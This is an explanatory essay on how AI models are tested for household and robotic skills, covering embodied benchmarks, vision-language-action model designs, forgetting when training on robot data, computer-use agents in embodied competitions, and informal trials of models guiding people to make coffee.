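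| Group | Task | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Object understanding | Count objects or people of a certain kind | 54.00 (o3) |
| Object understanding | Choose a gift for an occasion | 69.06 (GPT-5) |
| Spatial intelligence | Build a shape from blocks | 12.50 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) |
| Spatial intelligence | Assemble a jigsaw puzzle | 8.00 (Grok 3) |
| Spatial intelligence | Work out what buttons do by trying them | 5.00 (Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro) |
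| Social activity | Set a table | 28.68 (GPT-5) |
| Social activity | Tidy a room | 23.22 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Social activity | Pack a suitcase for a trip | 12.38 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 24.53, and Llama 3.2 had the lowest, 2.81. Zhang and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that these models are far from general intelligence.

The scores by group are hard to interpret. Models scored highest on counting and choosing gifts, but both tasks end in a written answer, while most of the others require a long series of correct actions. Models may be better at understanding objects than at spatial reasoning, or they may just be better at answering questions than at using the commands. The researchers also did not match the tasks for difficulty.

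The jigsaw scores are especially suspicious. All 17 models scored between 4.5 and 8, and Qwen-VL-plus, one of the weakest models overall, beat o3. When strong and weak models do equally badly, the cause may be something they share, such as the commands for placing the pieces.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any people and instead assumed that people could reliably do tasks that young children learn. That is surely true with real blocks, but children do not build towers by sending written commands to a virtual person. Without a human score, it is unclear how much of the 75-point shortfall is due to the models' limitations.

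### From a failed chore to a missing ability

All three tests invite the same inference:

1. The model had a household goal and commands that could achieve it.
2. It failed, and its hands were not the cause.
3. People who get the same pictures and commands succeed.
4. The model therefore lacks an ability that people have.
5. This ability is general, so the model will also fail at other tasks that need it.

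Only Butter-Bench supports the third step with a measurement. People using the same web page failed 5% of the time, and the best model failed 60% of the time. If a system with the necessary abilities fails as often as people did, and a system without them fails as often as the best model did, one failure multiplies the odds that the system lacks the abilities by 12. If people had failed half the time, one failure would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

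A capable system might fail partly because its interface is awkward. In the simulator behind AsgardBench, an object held by the virtual body floats at the bottom of the picture, and even people can find it hard to tell whether it is resting on a counter. Tupini and colleagues therefore drew a translucent hand over the picture. Without the hand, the success rate of the model GLM-4.6V on the same chores fell from 30.6% to 15.7%.

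Ready-made movements can also be a handicap. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports the data company Toloka's tests of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model chose preset movements from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it controlled the movements directly from what it saw, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder one. Both the movements and the access to pictures changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But someone who saw only the 25% result would have badly underestimated the model.

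Poor cameras are a less likely explanation for a model's failure if people can do the task using the same pictures. People found the butter every time using the robot's pictures, so the pictures contained enough information. The check for AsgardBench was weaker. The researchers included only tasks that a program could complete, but that program had perfect knowledge of the scene. This proves that the tasks are possible, but not that anyone could do them from the pictures.

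Unfamiliar controls can stop a system before the real task begins. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment with a robot dog at Anthropic in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. A team of people working without AI had trouble at the same point, so the failure is very weak evidence about whether either Claude or the team could have directed the dog. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything the human teams had completed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

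One remedy is to let models practice, because a failure after practice is better evidence of a missing ability than a failure on the first try. In a test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice attempts at a task with a simulated humanoid. The model then tries the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote.

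This test supplies no ready-made household movements, so it also measures the motor skill that the other tests leave out. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding a number on an abacus. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. In AsgardBench, putting down a dish takes a single command, so a model could do well there and still be unable to load a dishwasher.

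The last step of the inference, from lacking a particular ability to lacking a general one, is the weakest. Different models failed on Butter-Bench for different reasons, which looks more like separate weaknesses than the lack of one broad ability. If adding a sentence to the instructions fixes a failure, as with the wheels and the stairs, the model mostly lacked information. Failing to notice an absent user would be better evidence of a general weakness if the same model also failed in other buildings and through other interfaces.

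### Equal access for people

Having people operate the same robot is a good control only if they get the same pictures, commands, instructions and time as the model, and cannot look around the room beforehand. Their success would not show that the camera was good enough if they watched the robot from across the room, or that the commands were good enough if they could use their own hands.

People and models had equal access, but the test was not equally easy for both. Sharrock and colleagues designed their interface for language models, and on successful attempts the models were faster than people at every task. People still succeeded far more often, which strengthens the comparison. However, they had a lifetime of experience with offices and coworkers, so their scores show that the tasks were possible through the interface but not that people and models were equally prepared.

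Some other tests now let us compare models with people on the same task. *MirrorBench* (2026), a simulated test involving a mirror, includes a person who gets the same views and actions as the models, and a program that acts at random. The random program shows what score chance alone produces. If such a program had scored about 6 on the jigsaw puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, we would know that the models' scores there meant almost nothing. Composo's *DishwasherBench* is a dishwasher-loading game for language models that people can also play in a web browser.

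Comparison with human performance helps explain failures, but it doesn't test skills that the commands make unnecessary. AsgardBench's FIND command takes the virtual body straight to the right object, or to the closed container that holds it, so a person and a model could both get perfect scores without having to work out where someone keeps the coffee.

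## Combining language, sight and movement in one system

A planner that can choose "pick up the mug" and a robot that can pick up a mug might do a chore together. Whether they would count as one general AI matters for a Metaculus forecasting question on when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question, gives the conditions in full. Besides passing written tests and assembling a model car, the AI has to be a "unified" system. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it assembles the model. The rule is meant to exclude a bundle of parts that each specialize in one of the tests, in favor of "a single system applicable to many problems", and is not really an extra test of introspection.

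### What makes a system unified

This requirement mixes behavior (whether the system can report on what it is doing) with design (what it is made of), and a system can satisfy one part without the other.

Suppose a language model plans the assembly and calls a separate robot controller for each movement. These are two systems by design, but together they may well pass the reporting test, because the language model has a record of the last step it ordered. The quality of the report depends on what the controller sends back. If it sends only "done", the language model will report that the wheel is attached even if the wheel has rolled under the table.

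A single network can combine language, sight and movement, but it may lose one ability while learning another. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, used one set of weights to play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a model that could handle pictures and text and was then trained further on robot data alone. It learned to turn images and instructions into movements but lost all ability to produce language.

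The human brain has regions that specialize in sight, speech and movement, and damage to one can leave the others largely intact. If having specialized parts meant that a system was not unified, people would not count as unified either. People's explanations of their own actions are not always reliable either. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They showed a snow scene to the right half and a chicken's foot to the left half, which controls speech. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed, a plausible explanation that came from the left half, which had no access to the real reason.

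Behavior seems the better standard, as long as the test checks that information passes between the parts and not just that the system can talk. A tester could mention in conversation that the blue cup is cracked and later see whether the robot handles it differently, or swap a part during the assembly and see whether both the robot's movements and its report change. A system that only switches between specialized parts would probably fail, while a well-connected planner and controller could pass, as a person would. The question's wording allows this reading because it excludes parts that specialize in individual tests, and a planner that both takes the exams and directs the arm is not specialized in that way.

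The best argument for judging a system by its design is that any test of behavior is short, and a developer who knows what the test contains can connect the system's parts just well enough to pass. But outsiders can rarely inspect the design, and the question can resolve on a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The judges may therefore have to rely mostly on behavior.

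### A language model that plans and a controller that moves

In the layered design, a language model that also processes images breaks an instruction into steps, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each step into movements. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for planning, and Elon Musk has described the language model Grok as the future "orchestration layer" of Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Epoch AI.

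*EmbodiedBrain* (2025), from the Chinese company ZTE, shows what can pass between the layers. Its model writes what the robot should say aloud, a plan in which every step is either "navigate" or "manipulate", and a list of short commands such as "Put, Bread, Basket". Given the instruction "put the clean cups away", a system like this would work roughly as follows:

1. The planner looks at pictures of the kitchen and decides that the cups on the rack are clean and the ones by the sink are not.
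2. It writes a plan to go to the rack, pick up a cup, go to the cupboard and put the cup inside.
3. It shortens the steps to commands such as "Pick up, Cup" and "Put, Cup, Cupboard".
4. The controller carries out each command, using its own view of the scene.
5. The planner looks at new pictures and decides whether to repeat a step, continue or change the plan.

The short commands lose the most information. The word "clean" is missing, so the controller might take a dirty cup that is closer. The planner may have recognized that one cup is made of thin glass, but the command can't include that detail. ZTE chose the format because it is consistent and easy for a robot's software to use, and some of its training data also mark where in the picture the robot should go. Information is also lost between the controller and the planner on the way back. If a handle catches on the rack, the arm stops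 short, but the planner may see only a cup that is still on the rack.

Longer descriptions help only up to a point. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) note in *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's account of its model, that "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. Their model can therefore also receive pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate image-generating model makes these pictures and replaces them at least every four seconds. For our chore, a picture might show the gripper around a cup's handle. The pictures were critical when the team asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a refrigerator, because they had collected data only for the opposite direction.

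The layered design lets people teach the robot in words. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then trained a planner on those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Nobody had to record any new arm movements for the task.

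### From images to movements in one model

RT-2, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, was an early example of the single-model design. It was first trained on images and text from the web, then trained further to output robot actions as text. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) instead had an **action head**, an added component that converts the model's internal state into continuous motor commands, and its successors up to π0.7 kept this approach. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics followed in 2025. Its next version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, worked with a separate reasoning model that planned the task. Epoch AI reports that version 1.5 could plug and unplug power, USB and network cables on the front of a computer.

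Progress since RT-2 has been fast. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) compare models on four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. OpenVLA, from 2024, succeeded 4.2% of the time, π0 27.1% and π0.5 57.1%. The models did not all have the same training, so this is only a rough measure of how much the designs improved.

#### How an action head works

π0.7 has a backbone with about 4 billion parameters, which processes the images and text, and an action head with 860 million. The head produces 50 motor commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots.

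It does this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement, a method called flow matching. During training, the head receives a mixture of the correct movement A and random noise ε, which Lin and colleagues write as

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ goes from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct movement). From this mixture, the images and the instruction, the head learns to predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. Suppose the correct movement for one joint is 10 degrees and the noise is 2. A perfect head would predict 8, and five steps of 1.6 would take it from 2 to 10. π0.7 also uses five steps.

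The random start is useful because there is often more than one good movement. A robot can reach around either side of a bottle to get to a cup, but the average of the two paths would knock the bottle over. Different starting noise can lead to either path.

#### The cups again

A single model that puts the cups away doesn't have to reduce each one to the word "cup". π0.7's action head can draw on everything the backbone has computed about the scene, which may include where the handles point and which cups look dirty. The model still loses some information when it shrinks each picture to 448 by 448 pixels, which could hide a faint tea stain.

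Other models have a much narrower connection between the backbone and the head. In the model Lin and colleagues used, the backbone passes the head one compact summary of the images and instruction. In their tests, this helped the model cope with new tasks and changed surroundings, possibly because the summary leaves out details that were useful only in the training scenes.

A single model can also ignore the instruction. If every cup in the training data went into a bin for dirty dishes, the robot might put clean cups there too, regardless of the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for this by asking robots to put trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash, the reverse of the training data. Earlier models struggled, but π0.7 did much better.

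In practice the two designs overlap. For long chores, π0.7 controls the movements, while a planner with the same architecture keeps track of the chore and gives it the next step. Sometimes π0.7 also gets pictures from the image model. It is hard to say how many systems this is, which is one more reason not to use design to judge whether a system is unified.

A single model could also write its own plan before it moves. Lin and colleagues had models describe the next movement in words and then act on the description. This did no better than using the same descriptions only as training material, and sometimes did worse, probably because mistakes in the description carried over into the movement. But their simulated tasks had clear, immediate goals, so written plans may still help with chores that have many steps.

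### Speed, touch and memory

Robots need commands faster than large models can produce them. *EmbodiedBrain* notes that small models are quick but often worse at following instructions, judging space and breaking down tasks. Most of the robots in the π0.7 tests take 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, while the model's training allows for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. The model therefore sends commands in batches, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 from each batch before switching to a newer one. If a cup slips just after a batch begins, the robot may not react for up to half a second, even without counting the model's delay, and in that time a falling cup drops more than a meter.

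The planner and the image model run separately from the movement model, so the arm doesn't have to wait for them. The movement model uses the last instruction and picture it received, which may be out of date if the kitchen has since changed.

π0.7 receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, but no touch data. Robots can do some precise work without touch. Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key, which the roboticist who set the challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But camera images are a poor guide to how hard a gripper is squeezing a wine glass, because the glass may look the same until it breaks. Adding touch sensors would solve only part of the problem, because web pages and photographs contain almost no record of touch for a model to learn from.

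Long chores also require memory. A closed cupboard, for example, looks the same whether or not the cups are already inside, and *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, points out that a model that acts only on the current picture can't tell such situations apart. π0.7 builds on the memory system in *MEM* (2026) and can receive up to six earlier images from each camera, one second apart, so its visual memory covers only a few seconds. Its planner also has a list of the steps so far.

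Li Auto's system keeps a much longer record outside the model, including what happened during a task, what went wrong and what worked in earlier tasks. Even so, its action model succeeded only 47.88% of the time on the memory benchmark RoboMME, which was about three percentage points better than the strongest alternative. For the longer record to help, the model still has to find the relevant part and act on it.

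### Scarce data and broad training

Language models could learn from text that already existed, but most robot data has to be produced by people operating robots by remote control. Lin and colleagues write that robot datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than the text and image collections behind other models, and they cite an article by the roboticist Ken Goldberg about a "100,000-year data gap". Toyota's main study in 2025 used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Datasets have grown since then. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world data, or over 11 years.

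Robots' bodies also differ, so a movement that suits a short arm may be awkward or impossible for a long one. The best evidence that a model can adapt comes from π0.7, which was trained on shirt folding by small robots and then folded shirts with larger industrial arms. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth from above, which suits the larger arms better. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the arms remotely and had folded shirts with the small robots but never with these arms. The model adapted to the new arms about as well as the experts did at first, though people would do far better with their own hands.

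#### The Toyota comparison

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compares robot models trained from scratch on one task with models first trained on hundreds of tasks. The team ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the team randomized the order, and the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

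Training a model broadly and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the task in question, worked best overall. This matched training from scratch with a third to a fifth as much data for the task. When the task was setting a breakfast table, the model trained only on that task never finished. The broadly trained model got further with 15% of the table-setting examples than the single-task model did with all of them.

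Broad training helped most in unfamiliar conditions. On 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the fine-tuned models were clearly better on only three under normal conditions, but on ten when the team changed things like the lighting, textures and camera positions. This is good evidence that broad training helps with transfer, although the tests used two robot arms fixed at a table and did not involve moving around a home.

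The comparison is weaker evidence for a unified system, because fine-tuning produced a separate specialist for each task. One model learned many tasks, but without fine-tuning it had no consistent advantage over the single-task models, and it did worse in three of eight comparisons on real robots. The team suspects the model was hard to direct because its language component was small, and reports early signs that larger models have less of this problem.

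π0.7 is better evidence that one model can do the work of many. Without any extra training for a task, it roughly matched Physical Intelligence's own specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it was faster than they were at the last two. But some of its training data came from those specialists' attempts. It combined their skills in one model, and did not show that a general model could have developed all of those skills without them.

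#### Whether language and sight help movement

Lin and colleagues asked which other kinds of data help a robot. They trained 89 versions of a robot model and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Questions and answers about pictures helped the robots follow instructions and do new tasks, as did written descriptions of what robots and people were doing in videos. Data from other kinds of robots helped too. The version trained on the best combination succeeded on 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks, far more than the one trained on robot data alone.

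None of these additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks. Knowing more about the world apparently does little for movements the robot has already practiced, but it helps the robot work out that a request for "the writing tools" means the pens. A household test would show this benefit only if it included unfamiliar objects or instructions.

#### When skills interfere

More data can also make a robot worse. Ai and colleagues sorted examples of laundry folding by speed and quality and trained models on larger and larger shares of them. Adding the worse examples without labels could lower performance, because the model learned to imitate the bad folding along with the good. When they labeled each example with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, the model could tell good examples from bad, and performance kept improving as the dataset grew. At test time, they could then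 ask the model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

The clearest failure in the Toyota study was on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, where the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, far less than the single-task model. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. This looks like interference from the broad training, but another possible explanation is that some demonstrations began with the robot standing still while the operator got ready. The team found that training on these pauses could make robots slow to start. The problem also disappeared when the team changed the appearance of the scene, which would be odd if other skills had overwritten this one.

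Another result looks more like interference. When the team removed the pauses from the broad training data, the model without fine-tuning started unrequested tasks more often. It had the skills but did not reliably choose the one that matched the instruction.

### Losing old skills

Training a model to move can also erase what it learned from text and pictures. Yu and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

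A POPE score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, much as Toyota's model stopped producing language. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so a model that couldn't see would still get about half of them right by guessing. The model might still have been able to see and to find a cup. But the damage probably went beyond language, because in Lin and colleagues' study the version that lost its language was also the worst at new tasks.

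One remedy is to keep training on pictures and text alongside the robot data, but results have varied. Yu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in equal parts, and the scores still fell steeply. Lin and colleagues found that the right mixture restored the lost abilities and even improved on the original model. The mixed-training model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) scored slightly below the original on most general tests. The studies used different models and data, and Lin and colleagues started from a model with no special training in following instructions, which made it easier to beat. The results suggest that the loss can be avoided, but that mixing the data in equal parts does not guarantee this.

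Some developers protect the original abilities more directly. In π0.7, the action head's errors do not alter the backbone, which learns about movement separately through a compressed code. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) repairs the damage afterward by merging the weights of two trained models, without retraining either one. Keeping the original model fixed would preserve everything it knew but, as that paper notes, would limit how far the model could adapt to controlling a robot.

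Robots can also lose old movements, which would matter to a family that wanted to add chores. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe losses when a model simply learned from one set of real demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reached the more hopeful conclusion stated in its title. The two results may be compatible, because resistance to forgetting seems to depend on the model's size, its earlier training and whether it keeps practicing a few old examples.

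Yu and colleagues' solution, TwinBrainVLA, uses two copies of the same vision-language model, a design inspired by the two halves of the brain. One copy never changes, so it keeps its general abilities. The other learns to control the robot and can use information from the first. This raised the success rate on the four simulated tasks from about 55% to 65%. The extra size doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a single model twice the size reached only 56%.

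The copy that moves the robot can read the internal state of the copy that can still talk, but not the reverse. If someone asked why the robot had picked up a particular cup, the talking copy's answer would be a guess based on the pictures, much as Gazzaniga and LeDoux's patient had to guess why he had chosen the shovel.

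## When text or a screen can take the place of a body

A test of household skill could omit the robot body in four ways, each of which leaves out a different part of the chore.

| What replaces the body | What the model does | Who or what does the rest | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written description of a home | Reads about the room and writes what to do | The author of the description has already looked at the room and named the objects | Sight and movement |
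| A robot that takes written commands | Chooses commands such as "pick up the mug" | Other software grips and moves | Motor skill, and often speed |
| Motor actions written as text | Writes the movements themselves | Standard software turns positions into joint angles | Little on a real robot, but real friction, weight and wear in a simulation |
| A person who follows instructions | Looks at photos and tells the person what to do | The person walks, grips and pours | Motor skill, and any mistake the person corrects without being asked |

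### Written descriptions and commands

ALFWorld, an early example of a home described in text, adapted a simulated household benchmark called ALFRED. According to Tupini and colleagues, agents often succeeded in the text version but did far worse when they had to act in the simulated rooms. As in Brooks's example of the monkey and the bananas, whoever wrote the description has already identified what is in the scene, so the agent mostly has to put the steps in a sensible order.

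A robot that takes written commands, like the one in Butter-Bench, makes the model look at the scene for itself. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tried a more capable version with a cheap robot arm and a simulated copy of it. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol looked at camera images and controlled the arm in one of three ways. Its success rate on the same 60 simulated attempts depended heavily on which one it used:

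- **Direct commands:** Sol ordered each movement of the gripper and succeeded 35% of the time.
- **Programs:** Sol wrote short programs that located objects and moved the arm, and succeeded 67% of the time.
- **Programs and a robot model:** Sol also handed the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, a model trained on these tasks, and succeeded 85% of the time.

Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded 53% of the time, so the 85% is the pair's score. Sol contributed a great deal, since the pair solved 77% of the hardest layouts and Galaxea alone solved only 13%. But when Sol gave direct commands, it was very bad at grasping and got a single object into the bin in only one of 12 attempts. Anyone who took the 85% as Sol's own score would miss this weakness.

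The time limit also excluded Sol's thinking time. On the real arm, the median attempt took 197 seconds with Sol and 38 seconds with Galaxea alone. The delay does no harm when the task is to move a spool across a table, but it could when the task is to warm milk on a stove, because the milk keeps heating while the model thinks.

A model can be bad at directing a body even when other software handles the movement. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), nine models that handle images and text directed a body whose walking came from a shared motion generator. None solved the benchmark, and all found many more targets than they reached. Asking them where the refrigerator is in a photograph would have given them credit for finding it without testing whether they could reach it. *Show-Harness* (2026) suggests that such problems can arise because a model that only sets goals for a controller doesn't see how the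 controller carries them out.

### Movements written as text

A model can also write the motor actions itself, as RT-2 did. Leet and colleagues came close to this in a test where nine general-purpose models controlled real robot arms. For each arm, the model wrote a position, three angles and how far to open the gripper, and standard software worked out the joint angles. With a limit of 40 actions, the best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points, mostly by finishing parts of tasks.

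A model using this kind of text interface still has to solve most of the physical problem. To stack bowls, for example, the gripper had to pinch a bowl's thin wall, and its reading was about the same whether it held the wall or nothing. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl. The weaker ones often misinterpreted the reading and wasted actions grasping bowls they already held. The five stronger models finished this task in at least 70% of attempts, and the four weaker ones in at most 25%.

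If a written exam asked how to check whether a gripper is holding something, the question would reveal that a check is needed, which the weaker models often failed to realize.

### A computer-use agent in four competitions

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) argue that such an agent can do embodied tasks if someone builds the right software. They wrote four programs that each show a scene and provide buttons for acting in it. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It could send up to 16 clicks or keystrokes before receiving a new screenshot.

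Aggarwal and Welleck entered the agent in four competitions at workshops of ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference. They changed the software for each competition but kept the agent's design and general instructions the same. The table gives the official results, with all scores out of 100. The last two columns come from a separate comparison on validation data, in which the agent ran the same operations through either the screen or text commands.

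| Competition and task | Place | Agent's score | Best other entry | Using the screen | Using text commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse: move through a virtual building to a place described in words | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| DialNav: reach a destination by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | – | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| OpenSUN3D: mark the part of a 3D scan that an action requires, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
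| MeViSv2-Text: mark the moving objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

These are strong results for an agent that nobody had tuned for any of the competitions. In VLNVerse, it also followed the reference routes more closely than all but two of the 74 entries. The winning score in OpenSUN3D was only about 26 out of 100, so first place doesn't mean the agent could reliably find a drawer handle.

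Scores with the screen and with text commands were within four points of each other, and the screen did better in two of the four competitions. For these tasks, it apparently matters little whether a model clicks a button or writes the equivalent command. But this result is about how to give commands to software, and it doesn't show that a written description could replace the view of the scene.

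#### What the competitions left out

None of the four tasks required the agent to touch or lift anything. Two involved navigation, and two involved marking things in a scan or a video.

The software also contained specialist models. In OpenSUN3D, one turned the agent's clicks into precise 3D outlines, and another, trained on the same kind of data as the competition, proposed parts for the agent to consider. In MeViSv2-Text, SAM 3 outlined the objects and followed them through the video. The guide in DialNav was a separate model that was given the destination. The agent chose where to look, what to click and which outline to keep, but its results don't show that it could have drawn the outlines itself.

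#### The experiment with two robot arms

Aggarwal and Welleck also tested manipulation in a simulation where two robot arms work with a gift box. They trained π0.5, which has an action head, and Qwen3.5, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model for images and text, on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks. Qwen3.5 wrote its movements as text. On 1,000 versions of the tasks that neither model had seen, Qwen3.5 succeeded 56% of the time and π0.5 59%. If each model made 1,000 attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the three-point gap could easily be chance.

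Qwen3.5 took about 400 milliseconds to write an action. Since each action could cover a longer movement, the model was idle about 70% of the time. But it received a new camera image only once a second, which is too slow to catch a falling cup. Aggarwal and Welleck add that a humanoid has many more motors than a pair of robot arms, so it would need a more compact way of writing its movements.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to control two arms without an action head. It is weaker evidence for the paper's main claim, because the model that controlled the arms was not the agent from the competitions. The arm-control model had also trained on demonstrations of its tasks, while the competition agent had no special training for its tasks.

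The arms were also simulated, and success in simulation may not carry over to real arms. Leet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 published entries on RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark. When the same researchers tested Astra on real arms, they stopped after 33 trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

#### The comparison with clicking

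Aggarwal and Welleck reply that precise clicking also seemed unachievable only two years ago. Agents had so much trouble clicking the right spot that developers drew marks over the screen or added a separate model to locate the buttons. Now a single model outputs the coordinates of a click as ordinary text. Aggarwal and Welleck expect robot control to develop in the same way, with training on precise locations, then practice in simulations, then work on speed.

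The comparison between screen tasks and physical tasks is persuasive for aiming, since finding a cup's handle in an image is much like finding a small button on a screen. It is less persuasive for physical contact, because a button doesn't slip, bend or break when an agent clicks it. Most software also waits for the next click. Aggarwal and Welleck name time as the main difference between the two settings, but force seems at least as important.

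Some results on real robot arms support their optimism. In another study that Leet and colleagues describe, Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task setups, which included assembly, throwing at a target and folding towels. However, it was slow and expensive, taking tens of minutes and costing tens of dollars.

Even if Aggarwal and Welleck are right about where robotics is going, a household test requires a body when the agent works through a screen. An agent that loads a real dishwasher by clicking buttons still needs a robot arm to handle the wet plates, and the arm could break them. The screen only lets a general-purpose model take the test without a special connection to the robot.

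### Guiding a person to the coffee

The coffee test is easiest to run when the model decides what to do and a person carries it out. Someone in London tried this informally with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their own home, sending the model photos from a phone and following its written instructions.

The result was a drinkable cup of coffee, but Claude misread much of what it saw. It mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue thermos mug for a French press and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although it sensibly asked for another photo of the powder. The kitchen had a real kettle on a counter that none of the photos showed, but Claude never asked for a wider view of the room and had the person heat the water in the saucepan.

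One reader counted three mistakes that the person had to rescue Claude from. The reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the whole job in an unfamiliar home, which makes one such mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes occur at random at this rate, the chance of getting through t minutes of work without one is

P = e^(−t/2.3)

which falls to 50% at about 1.6 minutes. Three mistakes are very little data, and the reader's 95% interval ran from about half a minute to eight minutes.

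Other people later repeated the trial in their own homes, with very different results:

- **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** made no real mistakes in a home that was smaller and tidier than the first one. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in the same home, though that run was not finished.
- **GPT-5.5** needed six minutes and made one arguable mistake, which was to forget to have the person open the kettle before filling it. The kitchen was next to the entrance, so the model did not have to search for it.
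- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5** both failed badly for one person with an espresso machine. One of them concluded that the machine was broken, when in fact it had repeatedly told the person to press something other than the power button.

These trials can't rank the models, because the homes, people and coffee makers differed, and an espresso machine is harder to operate than a kettle. But they show that some models could direct the whole job in a real home with hardly any help.

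#### What the person adds

The person supplies all the motor skill. Nobody had to tell them how hard to hold the mug or how far to tilt the pan. They also supply judgment that is easy to overlook. In the first trial, the person walked to a better spot before taking a photo and worked a lighter with an awkward catch without asking how. When Claude didn't notice that the saucepan was on the wrong burner, the person moved it, whereas a robot that did only what it was told would have heated an empty burner.

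The setup also puts the model at a disadvantage. A person looking for the kitchen sees every door they pass, while the model sees only a few still photos. Giving instructions from a distance is hard for people too. A technician who supports industrial equipment described asking someone to check that all the cables were properly connected. It took them 20 minutes to discover that one cable was missing.

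Stricter rules would make this a much better test. The person should do only what the instructions say, send photos only when the model asks, and record every time they have to help. To check that the photos are good enough, someone who has never seen the home should guide another helper under the same rules. This test would not measure whether a robot could pour, but it would cover finding the kitchen, recognizing the coffee maker and noticing mistakes, which written questions test poorly.

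### Two models that tie on paper

A written test can miss a large difference between models. Suppose models A and B both score 92% on written questions about making coffee, and each starts with a correct plan 92% of the time in a real kitchen. Both can state that the robot should stop the machine and move the cup if coffee is pouring outside the cup.

In the kitchen, both direct the same robot arm through ten steps, and the arm gets each step right 95% of the time on the first try. Model A notices and can correct 90% of the failed steps, but B only 20%. With one more try after each failure that the model catches, the formula for recovery gives:

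| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | 92% | 92% |
| Success per step | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 99.3% | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 96.0% |
| All ten steps | 93% | 66% |
| Correct plan and all ten steps | 86% | 61% |

This 25-point gap does not appear on the written test, because a question about a spill has to mention the spill. With 50 kitchen attempts per model, the gap would be about three times its standard error.

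Testers could also find the difference without a robot by showing both models short videos of the arm at work and asking after each step whether it had succeeded. The models would still answer in writing, but A would score far higher than B. A substitute can therefore work if it measures the ability that separates the models. Testers rarely know in advance which ability that is, so they have to compare the substitute's scores with results from real robots.

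### What would justify a substitute test

A substitute would be a good replacement for tests on real robots if its scores met these conditions:

- They put different models in the same order as real robots do.
- They continue to do so for models that came out after the test.
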